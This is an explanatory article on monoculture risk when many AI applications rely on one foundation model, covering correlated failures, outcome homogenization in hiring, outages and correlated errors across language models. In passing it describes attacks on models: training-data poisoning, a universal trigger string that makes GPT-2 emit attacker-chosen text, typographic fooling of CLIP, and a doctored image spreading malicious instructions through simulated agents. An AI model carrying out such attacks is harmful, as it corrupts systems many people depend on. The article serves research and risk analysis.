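# Homogenization and monoculture risk when many AI applications depend on one general model

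## Why could one model underneath many applications be a single point of failure?

Homogenization in artificial intelligence means that many different applications come to be built with the same methods, and eventually on the same model. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) gave the word this meaning in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report with more than 100 contributors. They argued that improving a shared model improves every product built on it at once, but that a defect can also reach all of them. This makes the model a single point of failure, a component whose fault makes everything that depends on it fail.

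### From a general model to an application

Developers train a foundation model on broad data, and they or others can then adapt it to many tasks. The training is mostly self-supervised, meaning that the training tasks come from the raw data and don't need to be labelled by hand. For example, Google's language model BERT learned to predict words missing from sentences. With enough of this training, a model learns patterns that are useful for much more than filling gaps.

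Developers can adapt a general model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on examples from the task. With larger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, they can instead describe the task in a prompt and leave the model unchanged. A finished product usually has other layers too, such as rules that restrict the output, classifiers that catch toxic text, and checks of an answer against relevant documents. Bommasani and colleagues considered these layers important, arguing that a model capable of producing toxic content might be tolerable if the product around it includes the right precautions. A defect in the model becomes a defect in the product when these layers miss it, so the people who build them have to know what to look for.

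AI applications had been sharing more of their components for decades before they began to share trained models. In the 1990s machine learning began to replace hand-written procedures, and a single learning algorithm, such as logistic regression, could serve a wide range of applications. Experts still had to choose which features of the data the algorithm would use for each task. From about 2010 deep learning took over much of that work, and one network architecture (the layout of a neural network before any training) could serve many uses. After 2018, applications began to share the trained model itself. By 2021 almost all leading language-processing systems were adapted from one of a few models, including BERT.

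That last step matters more than the earlier ones because teams that adapt the same trained model start from the same mistakes. When teams share only an algorithm and run it on different data, they get different models with different mistakes.

Bommasani and colleagues thought the risk of sharing one model was made worse by a second property, emergence, meaning that training produces behaviour nobody explicitly built in. Their example was GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), against 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3 could take on a new task from a prompt alone, an ability its makers had neither trained for nor anticipated. Faults can appear in the same way. A shared part with known weaknesses is manageable, since every customer can design around them. The developer of a foundation model cannot list its weaknesses, so firms downstream inherit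 flaws "blindly", as Bommasani and colleagues put it. Their argument therefore depends on both wide sharing and poor understanding, and understanding the models better would weaken the case against sharing them.

### How a fault spreads

Most plainly, applications built on one model can inherit its flaws. Bommasani and colleagues compared this to a manufacturing fault in a part that goes into many cars or airplanes. They gave the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, which classified an apple as an iPod after researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on it. If a firm built a face recognition system on CLIP's features, the system would still be sensitive to writing, and someone might evade it by wearing clothes with printed words. The firm's own tests may well not check for this weakness, which is unrelated to the system's purely visual task. Applications can inherit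 bias in the same way. Bommasani and colleagues cited an argument that BERT's measure of word similarity is Anglocentric by default, and that this could do harm wherever developers apply it without checking.

Corrupted training data is a second route. Developers have trained foundation models on huge, largely uncurated collections of web data, which almost anyone can add to. The Stanford report describes one experiment in which a few malicious files were enough to make a code-completion system suggest insecure code, and another in which attackers of CLIP-style models needed to alter as few as two of three million training examples. Poisoned data in a foundation model may affect every adaptation of it, not just one product. Attacks on the finished model can also carry over to its adaptations. Researchers found a single string of text that, when added to any input, caused models such as GPT-2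 to produce a passage of the attacker's choosing.

A shared model can also be a single point of failure for privacy. A model can memorise parts of its training data, and if that data was private, every product built on the model could expose it. Concentrating many firms' data with one provider is also a risk. Firms that used GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface had to send their own data, some of it sensitive, to OpenAI's servers.

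Finally, the model can become unavailable. Most firms access it over the internet rather than running it themselves, so if the provider's service goes down, their products stop working too. In 2021, Stanford's "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" discussed this mainly as a possible attack, in which someone floods the provider with inputs that take an unusual amount of computation to process. Since then, accidents have also caused outages.

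The same structure can also help defenders, because adapted systems can inherit strengths as well as weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues gave the example of a model hardened against deceptive inputs that keeps its resistance after adaptation. They called this a security "choke point" and likened it to an operating system, which is a prime target because so much depends on it, but whose maker can spend far more on defence than any single application could. This is a serious argument for sharing a model, though it is strongest for faults that the provider can find and repair centrally and much weaker for a bias that nobody has noticed.

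The Stanford report also said that "homogenization is not inevitable." Developers can broaden the perspectives in their data and apply constraints during each adaptation to remove an unwanted behaviour. Experiments with dialogue systems had shown that the persona a system adopts changes its measured social bias, which suggests that one model can yield varied behaviour. The report also called for more research on how far shared training data leads to uniform failures in adapted models. This more cautious position reflects what was known in 2021 better than the report's abstract, which says that all the adapted models inherit the original model's defects.

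### Ten services, one model

What exactly goes wrong when systems share a fault? Not, in general, that they make more mistakes. Suppose that ten services each err on 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same case is 0.01 multiplied by itself ten times, or 10⁻²⁰. If all ten run on one model and make only that model's errors, the chance is 1%. The expected number of failures per case is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 in both arrangements. For a million people who each deal with all ten services, the arithmetic comes out like this:

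| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Total failures | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People with no failure | about 904,400 | 990,000 |
| People with exactly one | about 91,400 | 0 |
| People with two to nine | about 4,300 | 0 |
| People failed by all ten | effectively none | 10,000 |

An auditor who tests each service separately finds 99% accuracy every time, in both columns of the table. The difference shows up only when someone follows the same people from one service to the next. Sharing a model has an advantage, since far more people get through without any failure, but the failures then fall on the same 10,000 people, who have no other service to turn to.

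Even partial sharing makes it far more likely that every service fails the same person. If only a tenth of each service's errors come from the common model and the rest are independent, about 0.1% of cases still fail everywhere. That is 1,000 of the million people, compared with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ per person when all the errors are independent.

This pattern is called correlated failure, which means that several systems fail on the same cases, or at the same time, more often than independent systems would. The independent column gives the joint failure rate expected from independent systems, as a baseline for the observed rate. This baseline is idealised, since some cases, such as a smudged scan, are hard for any system. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on similar ones that share components. The Stanford authors took the term from a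 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. The Stanford chapter on ethics also used "homogenization" for what monoculture can do to individuals, who may face the same arbitrary rejection again and again. A 2022 paper, *Picking on the Same Person*, named that effect outcome homogenization.

### The warning in 2025 and 2026

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), guided by experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists reliance on a small number of models among the main difficulties in managing AI risk. A few models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education that together affect billions of people. According to the report, comprehensive testing before release is very hard because one model serves so many sectors that neither its developer nor a regulator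 can easily survey all its uses. Fixing a model after release is also hard, because repairs disrupt the operations of everyone who depends on it. The report also notes that models from separate developers may share vulnerabilities, in which case counting suppliers would overstate the diversity.

They report little improvement on the other premise of the 2021 argument, that models are poorly understood, since researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had already noted that little research existed on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI.

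In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to AI agents, which act on their own and increasingly interact with one another. They describe a network in which a few nodes, the underlying models, have far more connections than the rest. Agents built on the same model would share its failure modes, security holes and biases, and overlap in the training data of different models could make this worse. They distinguish this from error propagation, where a fault passes from agent to agent. In one experiment on propagation, a single doctored image spread malicious instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. Agents that share a model can fail together even if they never communicate.

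Hammond and colleagues' forecast depends on the number of leading models staying small. The high cost of building them suggests it will, though a footnote acknowledges that new developers such as DeepSeek had recently built state-of-the-art models more cheaply. As safeguards, they suggest diversifying the models beneath agents, monitoring for correlated behaviour and rolling out updates gradually.

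Financial regulators became concerned about this risk through their experience with cloud computing. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified concentration among providers of models and infrastructure as a channel for systemic risk. The paper adds that each firm can assess its own dependence on a supplier, but no firm can fully observe how much its failures coincide with those of other firms.

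### What has gone wrong so far

Outages are well documented. Late on 9 June 2025, Pacific time, a routine operating system update disconnected many of the GPU servers that run OpenAI's models from the network. OpenAI recorded error rates that peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT users and about 25% for users of its API, which other companies' products use to call its models. The worst period lasted from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. the next day. A single maintenance job at OpenAI thus degraded service for every sort of product that relied on the API. This was a visible loss of service, in which requests failed, rather than a case of the models giving the same wrong answers everywhere.

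Problems with a model can also affect products that depend on it. On 16 July 2026, users of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that offers models from several companies, ran into errors with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports an average error rate of 1.4% over about four and a half hours, with a peak of 30.85%, and attributes the errors to an upstream model provider. Users could avoid them by picking another model. McNeal's *Anthropic's Claude is experiencing a widespread outage, causing elevated errors* (2026) reports that a disruption on 13 November affected Anthropic's own chatbot, coding tool and API. A provider can also withdraw a model deliberately, as Anthropic did when it suspended access to two of its models in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026).

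During an outage, an application needs a substitute model that still works, and switching to another developer's model does not guarantee one. For over three hours on 12 June 2025, an outage at one of its model providers left GitHub Copilot with no access to Google's Gemini models and reduced access to Anthropic's Claude models (GitHub, 2025). Both developers' models evidently depended in part on one supplier. *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that the three services had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, though nobody gave a clear cause and the overlap may have been a coincidence.

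Shared errors are less well documented. No public record from 2025 or 2026 shows, with comparable evidence, a flaw in one trained model producing the same wrong answers across many companies' products. The nearest case is a period of poor answers from Claude in August and September 2025, caused by three bugs in the infrastructure that serves the models rather than by a flaw in a trained model. Some requests went to the wrong servers, and some answers contained odd characters or broken code. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) lists the API among the affected services, so outside products were exposed, but it names none that were harmed. InfoQ reports that one bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The bugs probably affected requests according to how the servers handled them, without tending to affect the same person across products.

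The episode shows that a silent fault is harder to detect than an outage, which shows up on a status page within minutes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) noted that the trouble looked at first like normal variation, and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported Anthropic's admission that it had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Reports from users helped the company isolate the bugs. An error that a model makes about one kind of applicant or patient triggers no alert, and each product's average accuracy can stay high, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Running a second copy of the same model on another company's machines restores service after an outage, but the copy repeats the model's errors.

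## Do systems built from shared parts fail the same people?

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed the first formal measure of how often several systems fail the same people. They defined outcome homogenization as the extent to which a person or group gets "the same outcomes across different deployments". Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems built on the same data or models will produce more outcome homogenization. They tested this on small models, and overlapping teams studied commercial services in 2023 and real job applications in 2026.

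### Measuring joint failure

The definition covers good outcomes as well as bad ones, but the measure counts only systemic failure, where every system fails the same person. It divides the observed rate of systemic failure by the baseline of independence, which is the product of the systems' own failure rates:

*H* = P(all *k* systems fail the same person) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)

Suppose two systems each fail 20% of people. If their errors were independent, both would fail the same 4% of people (20% of 20%). If both fail the same 10%, *H* is 10/4 = 2.5. Two identical systems fail the same 20%, so *H* is 5. An *H* of 1 matches independence, and an *H* of 0 means that no one is failed by both systems.

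*H* can be high even when few people are shut out. Two identical systems that each fail 1% of people have an *H* of 100, although they shut out far fewer people than the pair with an *H* of 5. Bommasani and colleagues chose a ratio to detect homogenization in accurate systems too. It makes sense to read *H* alongside the raw percentage of people shut out.

In the 2022 experiments, a failure is a wrong answer. In hiring, there is often no right answer to check against, so a failure can be a rejection, and some rejections are justified. The paper's example is an aspiring lawyer rejected for not having passed the bar exam.

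*H* can also be calculated for groups, using each group's failure rates in place of each person's results. Bommasani and colleagues show with four people how much the two versions can differ. Alice and Angelique belong to one group, Bob and Bernardo to another. If two systems both fail Alice and Bob and nobody else, half the people are failed by both systems, against an expected quarter, so *H* is 2 for individuals. But each system fails exactly half of each group, so the group version is 1. The group version would also be 1 if one system failed Alice and Bob and the other failed Angelique and Bernardo, even though nobody would be failed by both. An audit that only compares racial groups can therefore miss that every system is failing the same people.

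### Sharing training data

Bommasani and colleagues ran the data-sharing experiments on German Credit, a set of 1,000 credit records, and on US census survey data on 3.6 million people. They trained separate models to predict different things about the same people. With the census data, for example, one model predicted whether a person had a job, another their income relative to the poverty line, and another whether they had health insurance.

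In one condition, all the models trained on the same sample of people, while in the other, each model trained on its own sample of the same size, with no overlap. All the samples came from the same population, so the conditions differed only in whether the models shared training records. The team repeated this with four model families (logistic regression, support vector machines, boosted decision trees and small neural networks) and averaged 25 trials at each sample size.

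Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different records, though their error rates were nearly identical. Homogenization was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, where *H* stayed close to 1.

In parts of the census results, however, separate samples produced at least as much homogenization as shared ones. The gap also narrowed as the samples grew, because two large random samples from one population are nearly interchangeable. Foundation models have enormous training sets, so two developers who draw on the same source may gain little diversity from using different records.

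These experiments also differ from the hiring and lending decisions that people worry about. A person "fails everywhere" in them when the models wrongly predict that person's job, income and insurance, which is different from being turned down by ten employers.

### Sharing a foundation model

The experiments closest to the 2021 Stanford report's argument gave surprising results. Bommasani and colleagues took photographs of celebrities and trained models to detect earrings and necklaces. They did this in three ways:

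- **Training from scratch:** the model starts from random parameters and learns only from the celebrity photographs.
- **Fine-tuning:** the model starts as CLIP, and training adjusts all of its parameters.
- **Linear probing:** CLIP stays frozen, and training fits only a simple classifier on top of its features.

The models trained from scratch were the most homogeneous, followed by the probed models and then the fine-tuned ones. The hypothesis predicted the most homogenization with probing, which keeps the most of the shared model, and the least with training from scratch, which keeps none of it. It therefore held only between probing and fine-tuning, the two methods that used CLIP.

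The team suspects that the models trained from scratch all picked up the quirks of one small dataset, while CLIP's much broader training protected the models adapted from it. If so, the experiment compared two kinds of sharing, because the models without a shared foundation were still all trained on the same photographs. The result counts against the simple claim that moving applications onto one foundation model always makes their failures more alike, since the realistic alternative may be several narrow models trained on the same narrow data. It does not show that sharing a foundation model is harmless.

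The numbers behind this result may also be fragile. Bommasani and colleagues had planned to include eyeglasses and neckties but dropped them because no face failed all four tasks.

For text, the team adapted the language model RoBERTa to four tasks, including sorting film reviews and detecting hate speech. The tasks used texts from different people, so the team could measure homogenization only for groups, which they formed by whether a text used male or female words. Probing was again more homogeneous than fine-tuning. They also tried BitFit, which adjusts only 0.08% of the parameters, and found it about as homogeneous as full fine-tuning. If homogenization depended only on the number of shared parameters, BitFit should have behaved like probing. They made no comparison with text models trained from scratch.

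These are all small models from 2022 or earlier. The CLIP model had 150 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a paper on language models that screen job applicants, points out that the 2022 work did not study large language models. Prompting, like probing, leaves the shared model unchanged, so it might homogenize outcomes more than fine-tuning does, but the 2022 experiments did not test prompting.

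Bommasani and colleagues concluded that sharing parts can homogenize outcomes but doesn't fully explain why outcomes are homogeneous. They found good evidence of this effect when small models share training data, and mixed evidence when systems share a foundation model.

### Commercial services

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined nine commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three judged the sentiment of a text, three read emotions from faces and three recognised spoken commands. In all eleven test datasets, the three services for that task failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, the services had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If those errors were independent, all three would have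 failed on about 2.7% of the recordings. They all failed on 12.9%, which gives an *H* of nearly 5.

Better models did little to fix the cases that all three services got wrong. When one service improved from one year to the next, cases that both competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected, but only about 10% of the errors it did correct. One Amazon update fixed 78 cases that both competitors got wrong and introduced errors on 78 others that both got wrong.

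Systems could also fail together because some cases are hard for everyone. Toups and colleagues found that this explains part of the pattern. Joint failure was more common on faces whose expression human annotators disagreed about, but it also occurred when the annotators agreed. In a separate test on skin lesions, two dermatologists' outcomes were more homogeneous than those of two AI models, so people who share no algorithm can also fail on the same cases. The researchers could not test whether shared components caused any of the joint failures, because the companies did not disclose what their systems were built from.

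### Four million job applications

The evidence from real decisions comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for other firms. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics had no right to veto the findings.

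Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers count these as rejections because positions drew about 2,400 applications each and employers were unlikely to read those not recommended. The researchers did not see the employers' final decisions.

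Most people applied only once. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were systemically rejected, meaning they got no recommendation. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. As a rough comparison, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four and about 0.02% from all ten. The study used a more exact baseline, based on the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to. The observed rate of systemic rejection was above that baseline at every number of applications, and a statistical test ruled out chance as the explanation.

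The groups differ greatly in size, though. The 10% figure represents about 3,600 of 35,712 people. The 4% figure, which drew press attention, represents about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in an earlier experiment. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, which used a variety of screening methods. The baseline of independence fit these results well, and overall there was no reason to reject it. Among fictitious applicants with four applications, the baseline predicted that 33.3% would hear back from nobody, and 28.9% did. With ten applications, the figures were 6.4% and 3.2%. Some other counts were slightly above the baseline.

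The pymetrics records also show that averages can hide disparities between groups at individual positions. US regulators use a "four-fifths rule", which flags a hiring process when it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Pymetrics passed this test when all positions were pooled, with its models recommending 52.5% of Black applicants' applications and 58.3% of white applicants'. But 10.6% of the individual positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants, and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions that failed it for them. This finding concerns groups at particular positions and is separate from the finding that some individuals were rejected everywhere.

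### How much of the excess comes from the shared vendor?

The dataset for these employers includes 555 separately trained models. Only 42 served more than one employer, and none was a foundation model. The models shared the same games, the pool of random people they were trained against, and the training method. An applicant's game results also stayed on file for 330 days, so models that gave similar weight to the same results would produce similar decisions. Because the models shared these components, the study bears on the hypothesis, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be if the same employers built their screening tools on one language model.

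Part of the measured excess may come from how the study counts. It counts positions rather than companies, although Fortune (2026) described the result as rejection by one company predicting rejection by the next. A person may have applied to several positions at one employer. With 555 models for 1,746 positions, many positions shared a model. Someone who applied to three positions with the same model could get the same result three times, and the paper does not report removing such repeats. People also stop applying once they find a job, so those with ten applications may include unusually many people the models tend to reject.

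A simulation in the same study avoids both problems. Because the models always give the same score to the same game results, pymetrics could run a random sample of applicants through models for jobs they had never applied for, which produced results for 939 people on 495 models. Even the least successful person was recommended by 52 models. But nobody applies for every job, so Bommasani and colleagues also drew models at random from a plausible set for each person. A model was in the set if it had assessed at least one applicant in common with a model the person had really faced. People needed 25 applications for the systemic rejection rate to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. Since 0.1% of 939 is about one person, the exact figure of 25 depends on very few people. Still, outcomes remain correlated when each application goes to a different model, so repeated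 decisions by one model can't fully explain the correlation.

The simulation does not account for differences between applicants, which could produce the observed rates even if employers shared nothing and decided independently about each person. For example, 15% of applicants might have some weakness for which every employer rejects them 88% of the time, while everyone else is rejected about 34% of the time. The average rejection rate would again be about 42%. About 10% of applicants would be rejected from all four positions and about 4% from all ten, as in the pymetrics data. These numbers are invented to fit, and an 88% rejection rate is extreme, but they show that the observed rates alone are not enough to establish a common vendor's influence.

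Whether using more vendors would help depends on what such a weakness is. If it were a real lack of skills that all these jobs need, separate vendors would probably find it too, and replacing pymetrics with ten competitors would change little. If it were something like a dislike of computer games, the vendor would be causing the rejections, and a competitor with a different test might recommend the people pymetrics rejected. Bommasani and colleagues had no outside measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

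The comparison with the 108 companies is an imperfect way around this problem. Kline and his colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing to each employer, so that differences in response would reveal discrimination. That removes most of the reasons separate employers might agree that one applicant is weaker than another, which lowers the correlation whatever screening method they use. The original experiment also generally did not send the same résumé to several companies, so Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés as belonging to one fictitious applicant if they matched on name, race, gender and several other traits. Finally, the jobs were all entry-level, whereas pymetrics screened for positions up to director.

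Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) says the contrast between the two datasets "suggests market concentration matters". That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the study observed only one vendor and didn't compare more and less concentrated markets. A stronger test would send the same real applicants through several vendors' systems and check whether people one vendor rejects everywhere do better with the others.

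## Do models from different companies fail independently?

If one vendor's system wrongly rejects someone, that person gets a second chance only if other vendors' systems make different mistakes. A business that buys AI from several suppliers to protect itself against outages needs suppliers that don't depend on the same servers. If it also wants to catch wrong answers, it needs models that make mistakes on different cases, which separate ownership doesn't guarantee.

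According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), a November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen separates concentration risk, where businesses depend on common suppliers, from correlation risk, where systems keep running but make similar bad decisions. Insurers count on their customers' losses being largely independent, and one weakness common to many customers' AI could lead to many claims at once. The researchers interviewed 50 experts, 36 of them Zurich executives, and did not measure how often such failures happen. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, also lists "model uniformity" as a separate danger from having few providers.

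### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly using answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, against 12.7% by chance.

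Some of this agreement is unsurprising because the models are related. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of theirs, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, agreement was about 13 percentage points higher when both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2 points higher when they came from the same company. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points and a shared company added nearly 7. A buyer who picks the best model from each company may therefore get less variety than the number of companies suggests.

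In a third test, 20 language models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues then simulated employers filling the same job, each interviewing its top-rated quarter of applicants. If every employer used the same model, three-quarters of applicants would get no interview. When 20 employers used a random mix of models, about 20% of applicants got none. If the employers had chosen applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% would have got none. The mix of models therefore fell far short of independence, though some of the rejections may have been justified.

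### What ten models are worth

The correlation between two systems' errors, *r*, is 0 if an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other, and 1 if the two always err together. Even a moderate correlation greatly reduces the value of adding more systems.

Suppose *N* systems have errors of the same variance *v*, and every pair has the correlation *r*. The error of their average then has a variance of *v*(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*. For *M* independent systems it would be *v*/*M*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent systems that would do as well:

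*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

As *N* grows, this approaches 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.4, no number of systems is worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, used this formula on four small open models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Zhipu. Each model had to pick the true answer from two options, in sets of 50 questions. Copies of one model can give different answers because a model chooses its words partly at random, but the copies still made mostly the same mistakes:

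| Which systems | Average error correlation | Ten count as |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of Mistral 7B | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| Copies of GLM-4 9B | 0.68 | 1.40 |
| Copies of Qwen2.5 7B | 0.61 | 1.53 |
| Copies of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| Different models | 0.40 | 2.19 |

Using models from different companies did help, but even at the lower correlation, ten models would be worth only about two independent ones. Begin and colleagues also let copies of Llama bet against one another in a simulated prediction market, where the price combines the traders' beliefs. Markets of 5 to 40 agents were right on 66% to 70% of questions, no better than a single agent.

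The researchers traced part of the similarity to preference optimization, a late stage of training that pushes a model towards answers that raters prefer. In one family of open models, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in the version with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the version with 70 billion. These comparisons are between copies of the same model, so they don't show that preference optimization makes different companies' models more alike. The questions also came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have raised all the correlations.

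*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found even higher correlations for larger commercial models. Spiro asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters.

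One problem with reading it that way is that the questions had already resolved, some as early as 2019, so the outcomes may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models gave extremely confident, correct answers. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before, but this check misses questions whose outcomes were in only one or two models' training data.

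The second problem is the definition of error, which is the forecast minus what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no). If three perfect forecasters each give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, they all have the same error on every toss, plus or minus 0.5, so their errors have a correlation of 1 although nobody made a mistake. Real events are partly unpredictable too, so some shared error is unavoidable. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. The Metaculus crowd was much more accurate than any of the models, which suggests that some of the models' shared error was avoidable, though people could follow the news while a question was open.

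### Similar models or hard questions?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) pose the most serious challenge to this evidence in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They argue that the amount of monoculture researchers find depends heavily on the baseline of independence they use and which models they include. Nikhil Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study, and Manish Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper on algorithmic monoculture.

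If two models never fail on the easy half of a test and each fail 40% of the time, independently, on the hard half, then each fails on 20% of all questions. The usual baseline multiplies these overall rates and predicts that both will fail on 4% of questions. The expected rate is actually 8%, which is half of 40% × 40%. This is twice the baseline, even though neither model's errors influence the other's. The same problem applies to the hiring records.

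Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a baseline from item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. It estimates the chance that model *j* is right on item *i* as

P(right) = Φ(*aᵢθⱼ* + *dᵢ*)

Here *θⱼ* is the model's ability, *dᵢ* is how easy the item is, *aᵢ* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the baseline could also account for a wrong option that every model tends to choose. Then they checked whether pairs of models still erred together more often than these probabilities predicted. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

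Strong models get the easy questions right, and the ones they still miss may have one very tempting wrong answer, which would plausibly explain why their errors are so similar. Kim and colleagues had acknowledged that their measure ignored such differences between questions. Flawed test questions can also produce shared errors. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions on MMLU-Pro, the test behind the Hugging Face results. On seven of these questions, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and some of that agreement came from such flaws.

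Jo and colleagues showed that the new baseline can also mislead in the other direction, by understating correlation. The method has to infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so if every model in the sample fails on the same kind of question, those questions simply look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the models' errors seemed almost unrelated. The correlation appeared as they added other companies' models, which got right some of the questions that OpenAI's models had missed.

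A more controlled experiment gave the same result. The researchers trained 40 random forests, a standard type of prediction model, to predict whether people in census data earned over $50,000. When the analysis included only forests, they seemed independent despite their common design. The researchers could see the similarity only after adding other types of model, and they concluded that monoculture is hard to measure precisely when it exists.

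They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any agreement. In the proof, each question has a hidden type that sets every model's chance of being right. Ten identical models, for example, are always all right or all wrong, so they need only two types of question, one where each model's chance of being right is 100% and one where it is 0%. Within each type the results are fixed, so knowing how one model did doesn't help predict how another did. The models therefore count as independent, even though they are copies. The same method works for any set of models, with one type for each pattern of right and wrong answers, so *m* models need at most 2*ᵐ* types.

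Researchers must therefore decide what the baseline may explain before any dataset can show monoculture. Jo and colleagues recommend justifying that choice in advance, trying several reasonable baselines and investigating when the results differ. For HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or so alike that the method missed the similarity. The Hugging Face results were clearer. Those models formed two clusters, which did not match overall accuracy or the subjects the models were good at but seemed to match who had built them. Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture was present.

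Their challenge weakens any claim that a raw correlation measures shared design, but it matters less for comparisons on the same questions. In Begin and colleagues' study, copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, while different models averaged 0.40. Question difficulty alone can't easily explain that gap.

### How often does the backup fail too?

Someone relying on a backup model mainly needs to know how often it fails on the same cases as the main model, rather than why. If a hospital's main system misreads a scan, a second system that misreads it too is no help, whether the cause is shared training data or a blurred image. Changing the statistical baseline changes how these shared errors are explained, but not the number of patients whose scans both systems misread.

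If two models each fail on a fraction *f* of cases, and the correlation between their failures is *r*, the chance that the backup fails when the main model has failed is *f* + *r*(1 − *f*). Suppose each model is wrong 30% of the time, roughly the error rate of the Llama model in the prediction-market study. An independent backup would also be wrong in 30% of the cases where the main model was wrong. A different model, with a correlation of 0.40, would be wrong in 58% of those cases, and a second copy of the same model, with a correlation of 0.68, would be wrong in 78%. A backup from another company would therefore be right in about twice as many of those cases as a second copy (42% versus 22%), but in far fewer than the 70% expected from an independent backup.

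Kim and colleagues' 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both fail. It is more useful to someone who runs two models and investigates whenever they disagree. When both models are wrong on HELM, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, and this check would miss those errors. Using one model to grade another has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their errors as correct whenever it shared them.

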